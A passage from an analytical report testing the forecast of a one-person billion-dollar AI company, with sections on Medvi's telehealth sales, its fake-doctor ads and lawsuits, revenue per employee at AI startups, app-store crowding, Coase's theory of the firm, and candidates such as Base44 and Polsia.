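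Medvi's Facebook ads had a similar problem on a larger scale. On 3 April, Buntz searched the ad library of Facebook's owner, Meta, and found more than 5,000 active ads for "medvi". Many ran under the names of doctors who do not seem to exist, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". Buntz also summarizes an investigation by Business Insider, whose reporters traced one supposed physician to an Angolan phone number and a page that had belonged to a gospel musician, and another to a clothing store in the Republic of Congo. After the reporters contacted Gallagher, the number of active ads fell to about 2,800.

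Gallagher blamed affiliates, who he said accounted for "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising. He told Business Insider that the company requires a disclosure whenever an actor or an AI image plays a doctor, and that it works to take down affiliates' ads that break the rule. In the 8 April statement, he said that Medvi had only "recently" learned of ads with potentially AI-generated practitioners and now prohibits them.

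The evidence that many of the doctors were invented is strong. It is less clear who ordered the ads, and nobody has shown that Gallagher did. But his claim to have learned of the practice recently is hard to believe. Medvi had disclosed in the fine print on its own website that people in its ads might be "actors or AI portraying doctors". On 3 April he was already on social media comparing the images to the stock photographs that advertisers buy.

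### The lawsuits

Two of the lawsuits over Medvi's marketing name the company as a defendant. In *James v. Medvi LLC*, filed in federal court in California on 20 March 2026, the plaintiff accuses it of benefiting from affiliates' spam email. He or she seeks $1,000 for each unlawful message and alleges at least 100,000 recipients. At one message each, that would be at least $100 million, more than Medvi's profit for 2025. *Siuksta v. MEDVi, LLC* began in May 2025 under a law against unwanted calls and texts. Medvi never appeared in court, and the plaintiff dropped the case after the court noted the default, so no judge decided whether the complaint was justified.

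A more serious accusation concerns a product that Medvi sold but did not make. In November 2025, a customer from North Carolina sued OpenLoop and the pharmacy Triad Rx for fraud and racketeering over tirzepatide tablets, alleging that digestive enzymes destroy the drug before it reaches the blood. The customer reports buying the tablets through Medvi, which is not a defendant. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon and hospital executive, told Harrison Dupré that there is no published human evidence for the tablets. A page on Medvi's main site still showed a bottle of them in April 2026.

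Medvi is also in a dispute with The Offer, a marketing firm that had sent it customers. According to Health API Guy, a newsletter on health technology, a rival of Medvi bought The Offer's business and with it nearly a year of data on how Medvi finds customers and what they cost. Medvi says it learned of the deal only when it became public. Medvi then left two invoices unpaid, for $845,205 and $216,330. The Offer sued and asked the court to attach Medvi's assets, securing them until the case is decided. Gallagher opposed the request in a sworn declaration. The invoices were dated a week apart, which suggests that other firms did much of Medvi's selling.

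Gallagher does not discuss the lawsuits in the parts of the April statement that Harrison Dupré quotes. He has defended the business model on social media, calling white-label telemedicine (selling another company's medical service under one's own brand) "a net positive for humanity". He credits it with forcing drug companies to lower their prices.

Since May 2026, regulators have acted mainly against other sellers. In June, the FDA posted 25 more warning letters to telehealth companies. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) names four of the recipients, and Medvi is not among them. In November, the FTC (2026) announced that five states had joined its lawsuit against Hims & Hers, which it accuses of sharing customers' sensitive health information. Neither agency appears to have taken Medvi to court, and no court appears to have ruled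 against it. Compounded drugs remain in dispute more widely. At an industry conference covered in Pifer Parduhn's *'Selling and marketing snake oil'* (2026), supporters argued that compounding lowers prices and widens access, while other experts voiced serious concerns.

### How much of the growth AI explains

The profile started an argument about whether Medvi is an AI success. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* calls most of the story "utter nonsense". That goes too far if it includes the sales, which the Times checked and nobody has shown to be false. Marcus, in *The back story behind the first "$1.8 Billion" dollar "AI Company"*, argues more narrowly that AI is not the only thing behind Medvi. Slotkin blames slow regulators and desperate customers for its rise.

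*Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup*, by the technology advisory firm Forrester, argues that using AI to create fake doctors and patients is deception. It distinguishes this from using AI to do the work of employees, which is the basis for the story of Medvi's efficiency.

The distinction is less clear than Forrester suggests. An ad with an invented doctor also saves labor, because nobody has to find a doctor, arrange a photo shoot or ask a patient for permission. Some of Medvi's savings may have come from skipping these steps. If so, its growth is weak evidence of what a founder could do with the same tools while following the rules, and an honest competitor might need more people or grow more slowly. Nobody has published figures showing how many customers came through the deceptive ads.

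Kobie Fuller, an investor who has advised Gallagher, gave the Times a more favorable explanation, saying that Gallagher suits the moment because he knows both marketing and the latest AI. Medvi also entered a market where demand was already enormous and the medical side was available ready-made. Few products combine those advantages, but Fuller expects there to be other companies like Medvi.

### Why $1.8 billion in sales is not a valuation

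The Times called Medvi a "$1.8 billion company", referring to its projected sales for 2026. Some later accounts mistook the figure for the company's value, including Pharma Now, which describes Medvi as "valued at $1.8 billion". Much of the sales money goes to the telehealth platforms and advertisers. A buyer would care more about the remaining profit and would pay some multiple of it.

| Multiple of yearly profit | Value at the 2025 profit of $65 million | Value if 2026 profit reached $292 million |
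|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 15 | $1.0 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 20 | $1.3 billion | $5.8 billion |

To be worth $1 billion, Medvi would have to be valued at a little over 15 times its 2025 profit. The last column shows the optimistic case, in which sales reach $1.8 billion and Medvi again keeps 16.2 percent of them as profit. In that case about 3.5 times profit would be enough, so whether Medvi is worth $1 billion depends heavily on its 2026 results.

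The profile gives some reason to doubt that Medvi would take in $1.8 billion that year. Gallagher said it was taking in more than $3 million a day, or about $1.1 billion a year. If it averaged $3 million a day in the first quarter, it would need about $5.6 million a day for the rest of the year to reach $1.8 billion. He was counting on new products, above all the men's health line he launched in February, which gained 50,000 customers in its first month.

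Profit seems to have grown more slowly than sales. Medvi's total profit since it opened was $70 million to $80 million, of which $65 million came from 2025. That leaves $5 million to $15 million for the last months of 2024 and the first months of 2026 together. With sales of $3 million a day and a 16.2 percent margin, Medvi would have earned nearly $15 million in one month. The total may be a loose estimate, but it suggests the margin shrank in early 2026, perhaps because Gallagher was spending heavily to launch new products.

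A buyer would also have to estimate how long the profits could last. Sales that more than quadruple in a year would normally justify a high multiple, but the FDA could restrict the main product, the spam lawsuit could cost more than a year's profit, and Medvi owns little that a competitor couldn't rent. The complaint against OpenLoop describes Medvi as one of at least a dozen nearly identical storefronts selling the same tablets through the same system. A cautious buyer might well offer a multiple closer to 5 than to 15.

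No buyer or investor is known to have made an offer. Gallagher had raised no outside money by April. The profile says Medvi has "no official valuation", and no later sale or funding round appears to have set one. Newer sales figures are also missing, and an August 2026 article in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, *Cum a ridicat un tip, fratele lui și 10 AI-uri, o companie*, still relied on the $401 million sales figure that Gallagher had shown the Times in the spring.

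## The case that small teams, not single founders, will reach this size

Some people agree with Amodei that AI lets companies grow with far fewer workers, but they expect the ones that reach a billion dollars to have ten or fifty people rather than one. Avinav Nigam, who runs TERN Group, takes this position in Khaleej Times' *How AI could turn small teams into billion-dollar businesses* (2026). He calls the one-person version "still a stretch" but says he already sees ten people doing what used to take a hundred. TERN's own AI assistant screens a job candidate in eight minutes instead of about ten hours, but the company still employs around 400 people.

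Startups were shrinking before the current AI agents arrived. Mint's *How staying small became AI startups' biggest flex* cites figures from the data firm PitchBook on companies at Series A, usually their first large round of venture capital. The median company had about 57 employees in 2020 and 44 in 2024, which is still far from a one-person company. Teo (2026), in *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale*, mentions research on more than 2,900 startups, which found that companies built around AI had fewer workers and fewer layers of management. He adds that this doesn't prove smaller teams are more productive.

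### Amodei on AI inside organizations

Amodei gave the small-team view some support in his May 2026 talk, when he said he was most excited about AI working within an organization of humans. He had already said that Anthropic was paying more attention to the productivity of whole teams. According to traeai, he expects a group of people working with a group of Claudes to produce more than the same people would separately.

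He also said that security checks, code review and design hold such a group back, because they soon fall behind when a company produces three or four times as many code changes. A team can assign a person to each of these problems, while a solo founder has to handle them all. Even so, he stood by the one-person forecast in the same talk.

### Revenue per employee at Midjourney, Cursor and Lovable

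Three AI companies come up often in this debate. Midjourney generates images, Cursor is a program for writing code with AI, and the Swedish company Lovable builds apps from plain-language descriptions. Their revenue figures are yearly rates based on current subscriptions (annual recurring revenue) or on a recent period scaled up to a year, rather than audited sales for a full year.

| Company and date | Yearly revenue rate | Staff | Revenue per employee |
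|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney, reported October 2026 | $500 million | about 107 | $4.7 million |
| Cursor, June 2026 | $2.7 billion to $4 billion | 300 to 700 | $3.9 million to $13.3 million |
| Lovable, July 2025 | $100 million | 45 | $2.2 million |
| Lovable, March 2026 | over $400 million | 146 | $2.7 million |
| Lovable, September 2026 | over $600 million | about 300 | about $2 million |

The Midjourney figures come from the research firm Sacra, as cited in Exame's *Startups de uma pessoa só* (2026). For comparison, Medvi's publicly traded rival Hims & Hers takes in just under $1 million per employee.

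Cursor's headcount is the hardest to establish. Exame mentions estimates from 50 to 300. *Cursor*, an article in the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, puts the staff at about 150 in late 2025 and close to 300 some months later. *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, by the Chinese business writer 鲍, reports 700. The lowest estimates must be out of date, because one vice president leads 200 engineers and product specialists, according to Forbes Croatia's *Ovaj startup dosegnuo je četiri milijarde dolara godišnjeg prihoda*. That article also gives the higher revenue figure, $4 billion a year, up from $3 billion at the end of April. 鲍's figure of $2.7 billion is probably a few months older. The most likely combination is $4 billion and 700 people, or about $5.7 million per employee.

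Even that number makes Cursor's business look better than it was. 鲍 reports that its gross margin was persistently negative, meaning it cost more to serve customers than they paid. Cursor depended heavily on Anthropic's models, so much of its revenue went to paying for them. A company that resells another company's AI can have very high revenue per employee and still lose money on its sales.

Lovable's record is more useful because it covers more than a year. *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) gives the figures for July 2025 and March 2026. In June, Stan's *Lovable* (2026) paired revenue of $500 million with the March headcount of 146, which would make $3.4 million per employee. But the company was hiring quickly. Colliander (2026) reports in *Svenska AI-raketen passerar 600 miljoner dollar* that it plans to expand its staff by 50 percent this year,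 to 450, which implies it had about 300. He also notes a dispute over how the company measures revenue.

If these numbers are roughly right, Lovable's revenue grew sixfold in 14 months and its staff grew nearly sevenfold. It needs far fewer people per dollar of revenue than most companies, but it still hired about as fast as its revenue grew, even though its product often spreads without a salesperson. *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes co-founder Fabian Hedin as saying two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use Lovable, often because employees found it themselves. This is some of the best evidence against the one-person forecast, because Lovable knows the tools as well as anyone and chose to hire.

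### Instagram and WhatsApp

Like Krieger's Instagram, the messaging service WhatsApp had a tiny team and sold for a very large sum before these tools existed. It had 55 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for about $19 billion in 2014, two years after buying Instagram. Dividing each company's staff by its value makes the old and new companies comparable.

| Company | Value | Staff | Staff per $1 billion of value |
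|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, 2012 | $1 billion | 13 | 13 |
| WhatsApp, 2014 | about $19 billion | 55 | about 3 |
| Cursor, 2026 | $60 billion | 700 | about 12 |
| Lovable, 2026 | $13.3 billion | about 300 | about 23 |

The Cursor figure is the price SpaceX paid in an acquisition it completed in August, according to *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026). Lovable's value comes from a funding round the same month, which the company announced in *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026). At an assumed ten times revenue, Midjourney would be worth $5 billion, with about 21 people per billion dollars of value.

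On this measure, the AI companies are about as lean as Instagram was, and WhatsApp was much leaner than any of them. That is a reason to be cautious about crediting AI when a tiny company becomes very valuable. WhatsApp had about 450 million monthly users but only about $10 million in revenue for 2013, less than $200,000 per employee. Facebook was paying for the users, most of whom had joined because their friends had.

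The comparison also partly supports Amodei's prediction. If a company could get by with three people per billion dollars in 2014, AI might have to replace only two of them. But WhatsApp had 55 people, and a company one-nineteenth as valuable might well have needed more than three, because some jobs, such as being on call when the servers fail, don't shrink in proportion to the business. The two-person, billion-dollar companies that Amodei mentioned in May would beat WhatsApp's ratio and, if anyone could identify them, would be the best examples for the small-team view.

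### Why companies hire at all

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could buy each piece of work from one another. He answered that using the market is itself costly, because a buyer has to find out prices, negotiate and write a contract, and can't foresee everything the contract should cover. An employer avoids much of this by hiring someone and telling them what to do as the need arises.

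Organizing work inside a company has costs too. As the company grows, the person in charge has more to direct and makes more mistakes. In Coase's account, a company keeps taking on tasks until organizing one more in-house would cost as much as buying it from outside.

Suppose a founder needs someone to run the advertising, and the work itself costs the same either way. Finding freelancers, agreeing on terms and checking their work costs another $30,000 a year, while managing an employee costs $20,000. The founder hires. If AI cuts the cost of using freelancers to $10,000 and changes nothing else, the founder stops hiring. If AI cuts both costs in half, to $15,000 and $10,000, hiring is still cheaper. (The figures are invented.)

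AI plausibly lowers both the cost of buying from outsiders and the cost of managing employees. The purchasing agents that Zhang expects on Alibaba.com would make outside buying cheaper, and Medvi's reliance on contractors is an extreme case of buying nearly everything. But agents can also brief new employees, keep records and track who is doing what, which makes a larger staff easier to manage. Coase noted that most inventions, such as the telephone, change both costs, and that their effect on the size of companies depends on which cost falls more. His theory therefore doesn't predict that AI will lead to one-person companies.

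AI seems to have led the media startup Every to hire more people. Its chief executive, Dan Shipper, assigns a whole product, such as a writing tool, to one employee who uses AI and can ask colleagues for help. He says in Business Standard's *Smaller is better in Silicon Valley's 'tiny team' moment* that this approach let Every build more products and grow to over 20 people, and that it would otherwise be "a much smaller company". More products were worth starting because each needed only one person, and Every then needed another person for each new product.

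Coase assumed that people would do the work, though, so his theory has a gap here. With AI agents, a company can take on more tasks, which is growth in Coase's sense, and still have one human. The founder's limited attention eventually stops this growth, much as an overstretched manager does in Coase's account. At that limit, the founder can build better agents or hire a second manager, and for now hiring is often the safer choice.

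### What a second person adds

When the owner of a one-person company is ill, agents can keep answering customers for a while, but nobody can sign a contract or change the agents' instructions. A buyer paying a billion dollars would worry about this dependence even more than the founder does, since much of what it was buying could leave with one person. It might offer less, or hold back part of the price until the founder had stayed for several years. Hiring a capable deputy could therefore raise the company's value by more than the deputy's salary.

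Some founders told Mint that a startup can have too few people to sell to corporations, which want a person to deal with. Cursor began as a tool for individual programmers, but by May 2026 businesses accounted for 75 percent of its revenue, according to Forbes Croatia.

Investors often prefer teams too. Data from Carta, a firm that manages share ownership for startups, show that solo founders receive a smaller share of funding than their share of startups, and that they typically make a first hire after about 13 months. Investors also want speed. *AI is supercharging the timeline from founding to unicorn status* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the venture firm Accel of 86 companies in Europe and Israel that became unicorns from 2023 onward. A fifth of them did so within two years of founding, compared with 5 percent of earlier unicorns. Matt Robinson, a partner at Accel, says in the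 article that the first company to serve a market well tends to keep it. A founder who believes that will hire even if working alone is cheaper, because a rival with ten people and the same agents could win the market first.

The last advantage of a team is a second opinion. Dashun Wang, a professor at Northwestern University, found in 2019 that small teams in science and technology tend to introduce new ideas, while large ones are better at developing existing ideas. His study predates today's AI and didn't focus on startups, so it is only suggestive. Wang told Business Standard that even the smallest human team combines different expertise, whereas founders who rely on AI have all, in a sense, "collaborated with the same person". Their companies may start to look alike, and a company whose product resembles everyone else's will find it hard to charge enough to be worth a billion dollars.

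### Control and ownership

Some founders would rather work alone and grow more slowly. Broca, who runs his AI company alone, likes making every decision himself because he thinks compromise leads to mediocre results, according to Sina Finance's *AI助力“一人公司”崛起* (2026). The investor Tomasz Tunguz told Mint that he expects many engineers and product managers to build very small businesses with $5 million to $15 million in recurring revenue and "be thrilled with it".

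Their choice can make financial sense. A founder who owns all of a business with $15 million in revenue has a stake worth $150 million if the business is valued at ten times revenue. A founder with a 4.5 percent stake would need a company worth $3.3 billion to have as much. Cursor's four founders each held about that share, worth roughly $2.7 billion at SpaceX's $60 billion price, according to Observer's *SpaceX's First Post-IPO Deal Mints Four Young A.I. Multibillionaires* (2026), but hardly any startup sells for that much.

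But a business like that is worth less than a sixth of the billion dollars in Amodei's forecast. The founders most willing to stay alone may be those content with that size, while those who want a billion-dollar company have the most reason to take on partners, staff and investors. Broca is in between, since he works alone but has taken investors' money.

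## The case that customers are the limit, not labour

AI agents make products cheaper to build for a founder's competitors as well as for the founder. Many more products then appear, but buyers have no more time to look at them, so products compete harder for attention and each customer costs more to win. Buyers can also choose among more products that do nearly the same thing, which pushes prices down. A founder with an agent for every job could still earn too little per customer to build a billion-dollar company.

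Angela Jiang of Anthropic allowed for this when, according to Eastern Eye, she made success depend on wider market traction.

### Twice as many apps, 2 percent more downloads

The clearest evidence comes from Apple's App Store. The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from July, gives estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Developers released about 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier and nearly as many as in all of 2025, when they released about 600,000. Downloads grew only 2 percent, to 17.6 billion. That works out to about 31,000 downloads for every new app, down from about 62,000. (These downloads include older apps, so a typical new app gets far fewer.)

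The Times attributes much of the surge to vibecoding, in which a person describes an app in ordinary language and an AI tool writes it. The pace was still rising in the spring. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) puts the first quarter at 235,800 new apps, which leaves about 324,000 for the second.

Sensor Tower can't see Apple's sales data and extrapolates from what it collects itself, as MacStories' *App Store Chaos* warns. Developers also faced similar crowding ten years ago, without AI. Birchtree's *2026 is on pace for more than 1 million new app* (2026) counts 1.1 million new apps in 2016, about what 2026 is on course to reach, and even Sensor Tower's lower figure for 2016 is about 890,000. In the years after 2016, users settled on a handful of apps and the number of new releases fell by almost half.

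Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, checked whether people use the new apps. They grouped apps by month of release and added up each group's ratings or downloads from its first three months. Monthly App Store releases rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total ratings were roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Among Chrome browser extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

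Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations and can't tell which is right: the extra apps may be worse, or good apps may be going unnoticed among so many. A careful solo founder can still stand out if the problem is quality, but may struggle to get noticed even with an excellent product if attention is scarce. The first explanation has some support, because if releases doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, the number of apps with that many ratings still rose by a third.

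The study also can't rule out a single large success. It excludes software sold to companies, and its Android totals are hundreds of millions of downloads for each month's releases. The 167,000 subscribers that a $1 billion company might need at $50 a month would barely change those totals.

Some free ways of reaching customers are getting worse. Glenn Fleishman, who writes about Apple products, receives three to five emails a day promoting new apps, and his colleague Jason Snell gets dozens, according to Six Colors' *Sorry, new developers, it’s vibecodetown* (2026). People on Reddit are suspicious of new apps. Digital Trends' *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple’s App Store* describes many App Store apps as copies of existing ones, and reports that moderators of the r/iosapps forum now send apps without a track record to a separate thread. A founder who can't get noticed in these places has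 to pay for advertising.

Spending on apps is rising faster than downloads, which counts against the idea that demand is fixed. *App Store-Umsätze* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) cites Sensor Tower figures showing that worldwide revenue from apps other than games grew 14.6 percent to $24.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while game revenue fell 4.5 percent to $19.2 billion. Combined revenue grew about 5 percent. But generative AI apps drove much of that growth, and in the United States the gains in productivity software came from general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to Huxiu's *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (2026). These assistants also take customers from specialized tools such as the writing aid Grammarly. Huxiu reports that only about 3 percent of American consumers pay for an AI service themselves, though that share doubled in a year.

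A working app can fall far short of a large business. Marco Pérez, a Chicago software engineer interviewed by the Times, spent seven weeks on his first app and made about $500 in profit. His second, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week and made $3,000 from 20,000 downloads, or 15 cents per download. A company valued at 20 times its profit needs $50 million in annual profit to be worth $1 billion. At 15 cents per download, that would take 333 million downloads a year, nearly 1 percent of all App Store downloads in 2025.

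### Amodei on nearly free software

In an interview that Mint reported in May 2026, Amodei himself told Emma Tucker, editor of the Wall Street Journal, that software would become cheap, "maybe essentially free". He added that developers may no longer need to spread the cost of a program over millions of users.

On 5 May, the day before he repeated the one-person forecast, Amodei also spoke about companies whose advantage is software that others can't write. Business Chief's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him as saying of that advantage, "I think that's going away".

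These remarks are hard to reconcile with a forecast that one person will soon build a billion-dollar company, especially one that sells software. If one founder can build the product in weeks, a rival can too, and neither can charge much for it. Cheap software makes it worthwhile to serve a few hundred customers whom companies used to ignore, but that suggests many small businesses rather than a billion-dollar one.

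Amodei expects cheaper development to make the software industry grow overall, even if some current companies "go bust", Dastin and Li report for Reuters. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts SaaS Pivot as AI Coding Surges* adds that he thinks any company of significant size has other moats, and that AI may create new ones. But a one-person company that is a few months old has had little time to build moats.

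Customers can also use AI to replace the software they buy. Fortune (2026) reports that investors who sold software stocks expected businesses to ask an AI model to do a task directly, or have a coding agent write a program just for them, instead of paying for an expensive product. In February, the launch of an Anthropic tool for legal work set off a selloff that erased $285 billion from technology stocks within 24 hours, PYMNTS reports. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, called the investors' reaction "overblown". If the sellers are right, though, solo founders will have to charge lower prices, and investors will also value their companies at lower multiples of revenue.

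### Price and advertising in a worked example

Suppose a founder has 167,000 customers who pay $50 a month. Each costs $10 a month to serve. Five percent leave every month, so the average customer stays for 20 months and brings in $800 after those costs. If advertising costs $300 for each new customer, the founder keeps $500. Replacing the customers who leave means winning about 100,000 a year, so the business makes about $50 million. The table adds competitors. (All the figures are invented.)

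| Situation | Monthly price | Margin over 20 months | Cost to win a customer | Left per customer | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rivals | $50 | $800 | $300 | $500 | about $50 million |
| Advertising costs more | $50 | $800 | $400 | $400 | about $40 million |
| Rivals force a price cut | $30 | $400 | $300 | $100 | about $10 million |
| Both | $30 | $400 | $400 | $0 | $0 |

The price cut hurts the company far more than the higher advertising cost does. At 20 times profit, the price cut alone reduces the company's value from $1 billion to $200 million. More agents can't make up the loss, because the founder has no wages left to save. Cheaper AI would reduce the $10 cost of serving each customer, but rivals would save the same amount and could cut their prices again. If the founder sold through the App Store, Apple would also take up to 30 percent of each subscription,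 which could reduce the $800 margin in the first row to $500.

How much advertising costs will rise is uncertain. Companies such as Google and Meta sell much of their ad space by auction, so a rival who also earns $800 from each customer can afford to bid nearly that much. But most new apps come from people like Pérez, who may not advertise at all. The figures from Sensor Tower and from Demirer and colleagues don't cover ad prices, so a rise is a reasonable inference, but nobody in this debate has demonstrated it. Agents that write and test ads may also lower the cost until competitors use them just as well.

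Even without close rivals, growth takes money or time. Winning 167,000 customers at $300 each costs $50 million, and each customer takes seven and a half months to pay back that $300. A founder with 10,000 customers who spent the whole margin on advertising would grow by about 8 percent a month and need almost three years to reach 167,000. If each new customer cost $100 instead, the founder would need a little over nine months. The odds of meeting a year-end deadline therefore depend heavily on winning customers cheaply, for example through recommendations from existing ones. Medvi grew quickly through paid advertising, but it sold a drug people already wanted.

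### What competitors can't copy

Supporters of the forecast can reply that code was never the most valuable part of a software company. A product has network effects when each new user makes it more useful to the others, as in a messaging service. Bhave's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company* rests its case partly on such a product with a global market. A rival can copy the program in weeks but can't copy its users, who bring in their friends for free. The dating site Plenty of Fish had this advantage when Markus Frind ran it alone. This is probably the best reply for a consumer product. But a network is worth little until enough people join, and Bhave's forecast is for 2030, not 2026.

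Private data can protect a company too. Analysts at the bank UBS think the software firms safest from AI are those that secure and manage corporate data, according to PYMNTS. That mostly helps established firms, because a new founder has no such data and a large company would hesitate to entrust its records to a business that depends on one person.

A brand becomes more valuable as the number of similar products grows, because buyers who can't test 50 apps choose a name they know. The r/iosapps rule also favors apps with a history. A founder with a large audience, perhaps from a newsletter or an earlier company, could benefit, while an unknown founder would find it harder to start.

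Regulatory licenses keep out competitors who have only a coding agent. They also take time to get, and a regulator may well expect more than one person to handle compliance. Medvi rents access to licensed doctors, and its rivals can do the same. A patented drug would be much harder to copy. A single large drug company could buy it for a billion dollars before any patient had paid for it, though probably only after years of trials.

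Speed may matter more than any of these, because the company has to be worth $1 billion only once. Base44's founder sold it four months after launch, before competitors could force down its prices, although for only $80 million. A buyer who expects copies will usually pay less. Still, investors sometimes pay a great deal for a company whose product others can copy, at least while its sales are rising quickly. Lovable competes with Base44 and several other app builders, yet its August funding round valued it at about 22 times its yearly revenue.

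The limit on customers also matters less in some fields than in others. Of the three fields Amodei reportedly thought most likely to produce such a company, developer tools look especially exposed to this limit, since their buyers are the people best able to build the tools themselves. Automated customer service needs fewer buyers, but the AI companies whose models it runs on could sell the same service. Proprietary trading needs no customers. Traders compete for the same profits, and a pattern in prices becomes less profitable as more of them trade on it. But a trader can keep a method secret, whereas an app developer has to let competitors see the product in order to sell it.

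## What counts as one person and as a billion dollars: the candidates tested

Commentators have named very different companies as the first one-person billion-dollar company, partly because neither Amodei nor Altman set rules for what qualifies. Judging a candidate requires deciding who may work there, how much work outside firms may do, whose billion-dollar valuation counts, and whether AI must have made the company possible. The table gives strict, middle and loose versions of these criteria.

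| | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The founder only | The founder only | The founder and at most one other |
| Contractors and outside firms | Only standard services, such as web hosting | Allowed | Allowed |
| The billion | A price set by a buyer, investors or a stock market | The same | Sales at a pace of $1 billion a year also count |
| AI | Does work that staff would otherwise do | The same | The company uses it |

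The middle reading is closest to Krieger's question and to Altman's bet. The Swiss business magazine Bilanz uses nearly the same definition in *Milliardenfirma mit einem Angestellten* (2026), a company worth $1 billion whose only employee is its chief executive. None of these definitions rules out contractors.

Altman used a loose reading when he thought Medvi had probably won him his bet, even though it had two workers and no valuation. Amodei seems stricter, since he did not count two-person companies as fulfilling his forecast.

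The strict reading would probably rule out every company. It allows services that a supplier sells to anyone, such as payment processing or access to an AI model, but not people paid to do the company's own work, including lawyers. A billion-dollar sale or funding round is hard to imagine without lawyers. Base44 sold for much less, and its founder, Maor Shlomo, says in Calcalist's *Vibe coding fever* that lawyers were still finishing the agreement the night before the planned signing.

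The strict and middle readings also require a price set by someone with money at stake. A sale is the firmest evidence, although part of the price may depend on later results. A funding round is weaker, because investors usually have the right to get their money back first if the company later sells cheaply. If they pay $100 million for a tenth of a company that later sells for $300 million, they can take $100 million instead of the $30 million that a tenth would bring. With that protection, they may accept a valuation above what they think the company is worth. But people who count unicorns normally accept these valuations, and a harsher rule for one-person companies would be odd.

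The company must also have one person and be worth a billion dollars at the same time. A founder who worked alone for a year but had 50 employees when the company was sold would not qualify. Nobody has said how long the two conditions must overlap, so a single day might be enough.

### Base44 had seven people when Wix bought it

According to Exame, Base44 is the most cited example of a solo success. *Solo founder, $80M exit, 6 months*, the Lenny's Newsletter introduction to a podcast interview with Base44's founder, Shlomo, says he used AI to write 90 percent of his code and turned down venture capital. He was also the company's sole shareholder.

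Shlomo told Calcalist that he had six employees when he sold Base44 in June 2025, two in customer support and four programmers, and that all but one had joined only 30 days earlier. Globes' *Wix acquires Israeli vibe coding co Base44* also gives six, but says that all of them had joined the month before. Other accounts put the team at eight, perhaps because they include people who joined around the time of the deal. Shlomo's own count is the best available, and it makes seven people including him.

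But these hires came late. Shlomo says he made them because he knew a sale was coming and Base44 would have to grow quickly afterward. If so, he had built most of what Wix bought with no more than one employee. Globes reports that by March 2025 he had put in only 30,000 shekels of his own money, a little over $8,000, and the product was already profitable. This is good evidence that one person with AI tools can build something worth tens of millions of dollars in a few months.

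Wix (2025) announced an initial payment of about $80 million for Base44, with further payments through 2029 if Base44 met certain targets. The initial payment included about $25 million in bonuses for Base44 employees who stayed, so the business itself cost closer to $55 million. Wix was evidently paying to keep the team as well as to own the program. If the six employees shared the bonuses equally, each got about $4 million, although most had been there for only a month.

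Base44's early revenue is also easy to overstate. Nolan reports nearly $1.5 million within a month of launch, but Shlomo told Calcalist that the company was taking in about $200,000 a month just before the sale. Nolan's figure is probably one month's revenue scaled up to a year. Wix's initial payment was about 33 times Base44's yearly revenue, if that is taken as $2.4 million (12 months at $200,000). At the same multiple, Base44 would have needed revenue of $30 million a year to be worth $1 billion.

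It passed that level within months, as part of Wix. Sacra's *Base44* estimates that the company's annual recurring revenue reached $59 million at the end of 2025, $100 million in early March 2026 and $200 million in August. At ten times revenue, the business would now be worth $2 billion. Shlomo might have owned a billion-dollar company by the spring of 2026 if he had kept it and it had grown as fast. That growth is a big assumption, because he sold partly to get Wix's help with marketing. By the time he sold, he had also stopped working alone.

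Shlomo told Calcalist that there will be one-person unicorns, because AI writes the code and fixes the bugs. "The only thing you still need is to pay for ads," he said. But his own hiring suggests that a founder may also need employees once growth speeds up.

### OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator but did not buy a company

Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw, an AI agent that he first called Clawdbot and later Moltbot. It is open source, so anyone can copy and change its code for free. It spread quickly in early 2026, and on 15 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI.

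Steinberger's announcement describes a job at OpenAI, not a sale of OpenClaw, though the move is easily mistaken for an acquisition. He wrote that he was joining OpenAI to work on agents and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and "stay open and independent". He said OpenAI already sponsored the project and had promised that he could keep spending time on it. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that Altman also said the program would be housed in a foundation with OpenAI's continuing support.

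Steinberger's announcement mentions no purchase or price. OpenAI may have offered him a very large pay package, but that would be pay for one engineer's work, not the price of a company. There was also little business to value. Fortune (2026) reports that Steinberger said he was losing up to $10,000 a month running the project.

OpenClaw may still be the closest anyone came to fulfilling the forecast before passing up the chance. Steinberger wrote that people were asking how they could invest and that he could see the project becoming "a huge company", but he didn't want to build one because he had already spent 13 years on an earlier company. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had approached him personally, so at least two of the richest technology companies wanted him. Given investors' interest, he could perhaps have raised money at a $1 billion valuation while still working alone. However, nobody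 made such an offer in public, and investors would have expected him to hire.

### Polsia has one employee but is probably too small

Ben Broca's company Polsia has the best claim to the "one-person" half of the forecast. In March 2026, Broca said it had reached a yearly revenue rate of $4.5 million with him as its sole employee, according to Allie Garfinkle's *The one-person unicorn: Myth, miracle, or the future of startups?* (Fortune, 2026). He was still working alone that summer, and NDTV Profit's *One Founder, AI Workforce* cites a Wall Street Journal report that he was on track for $10 million in 2026.

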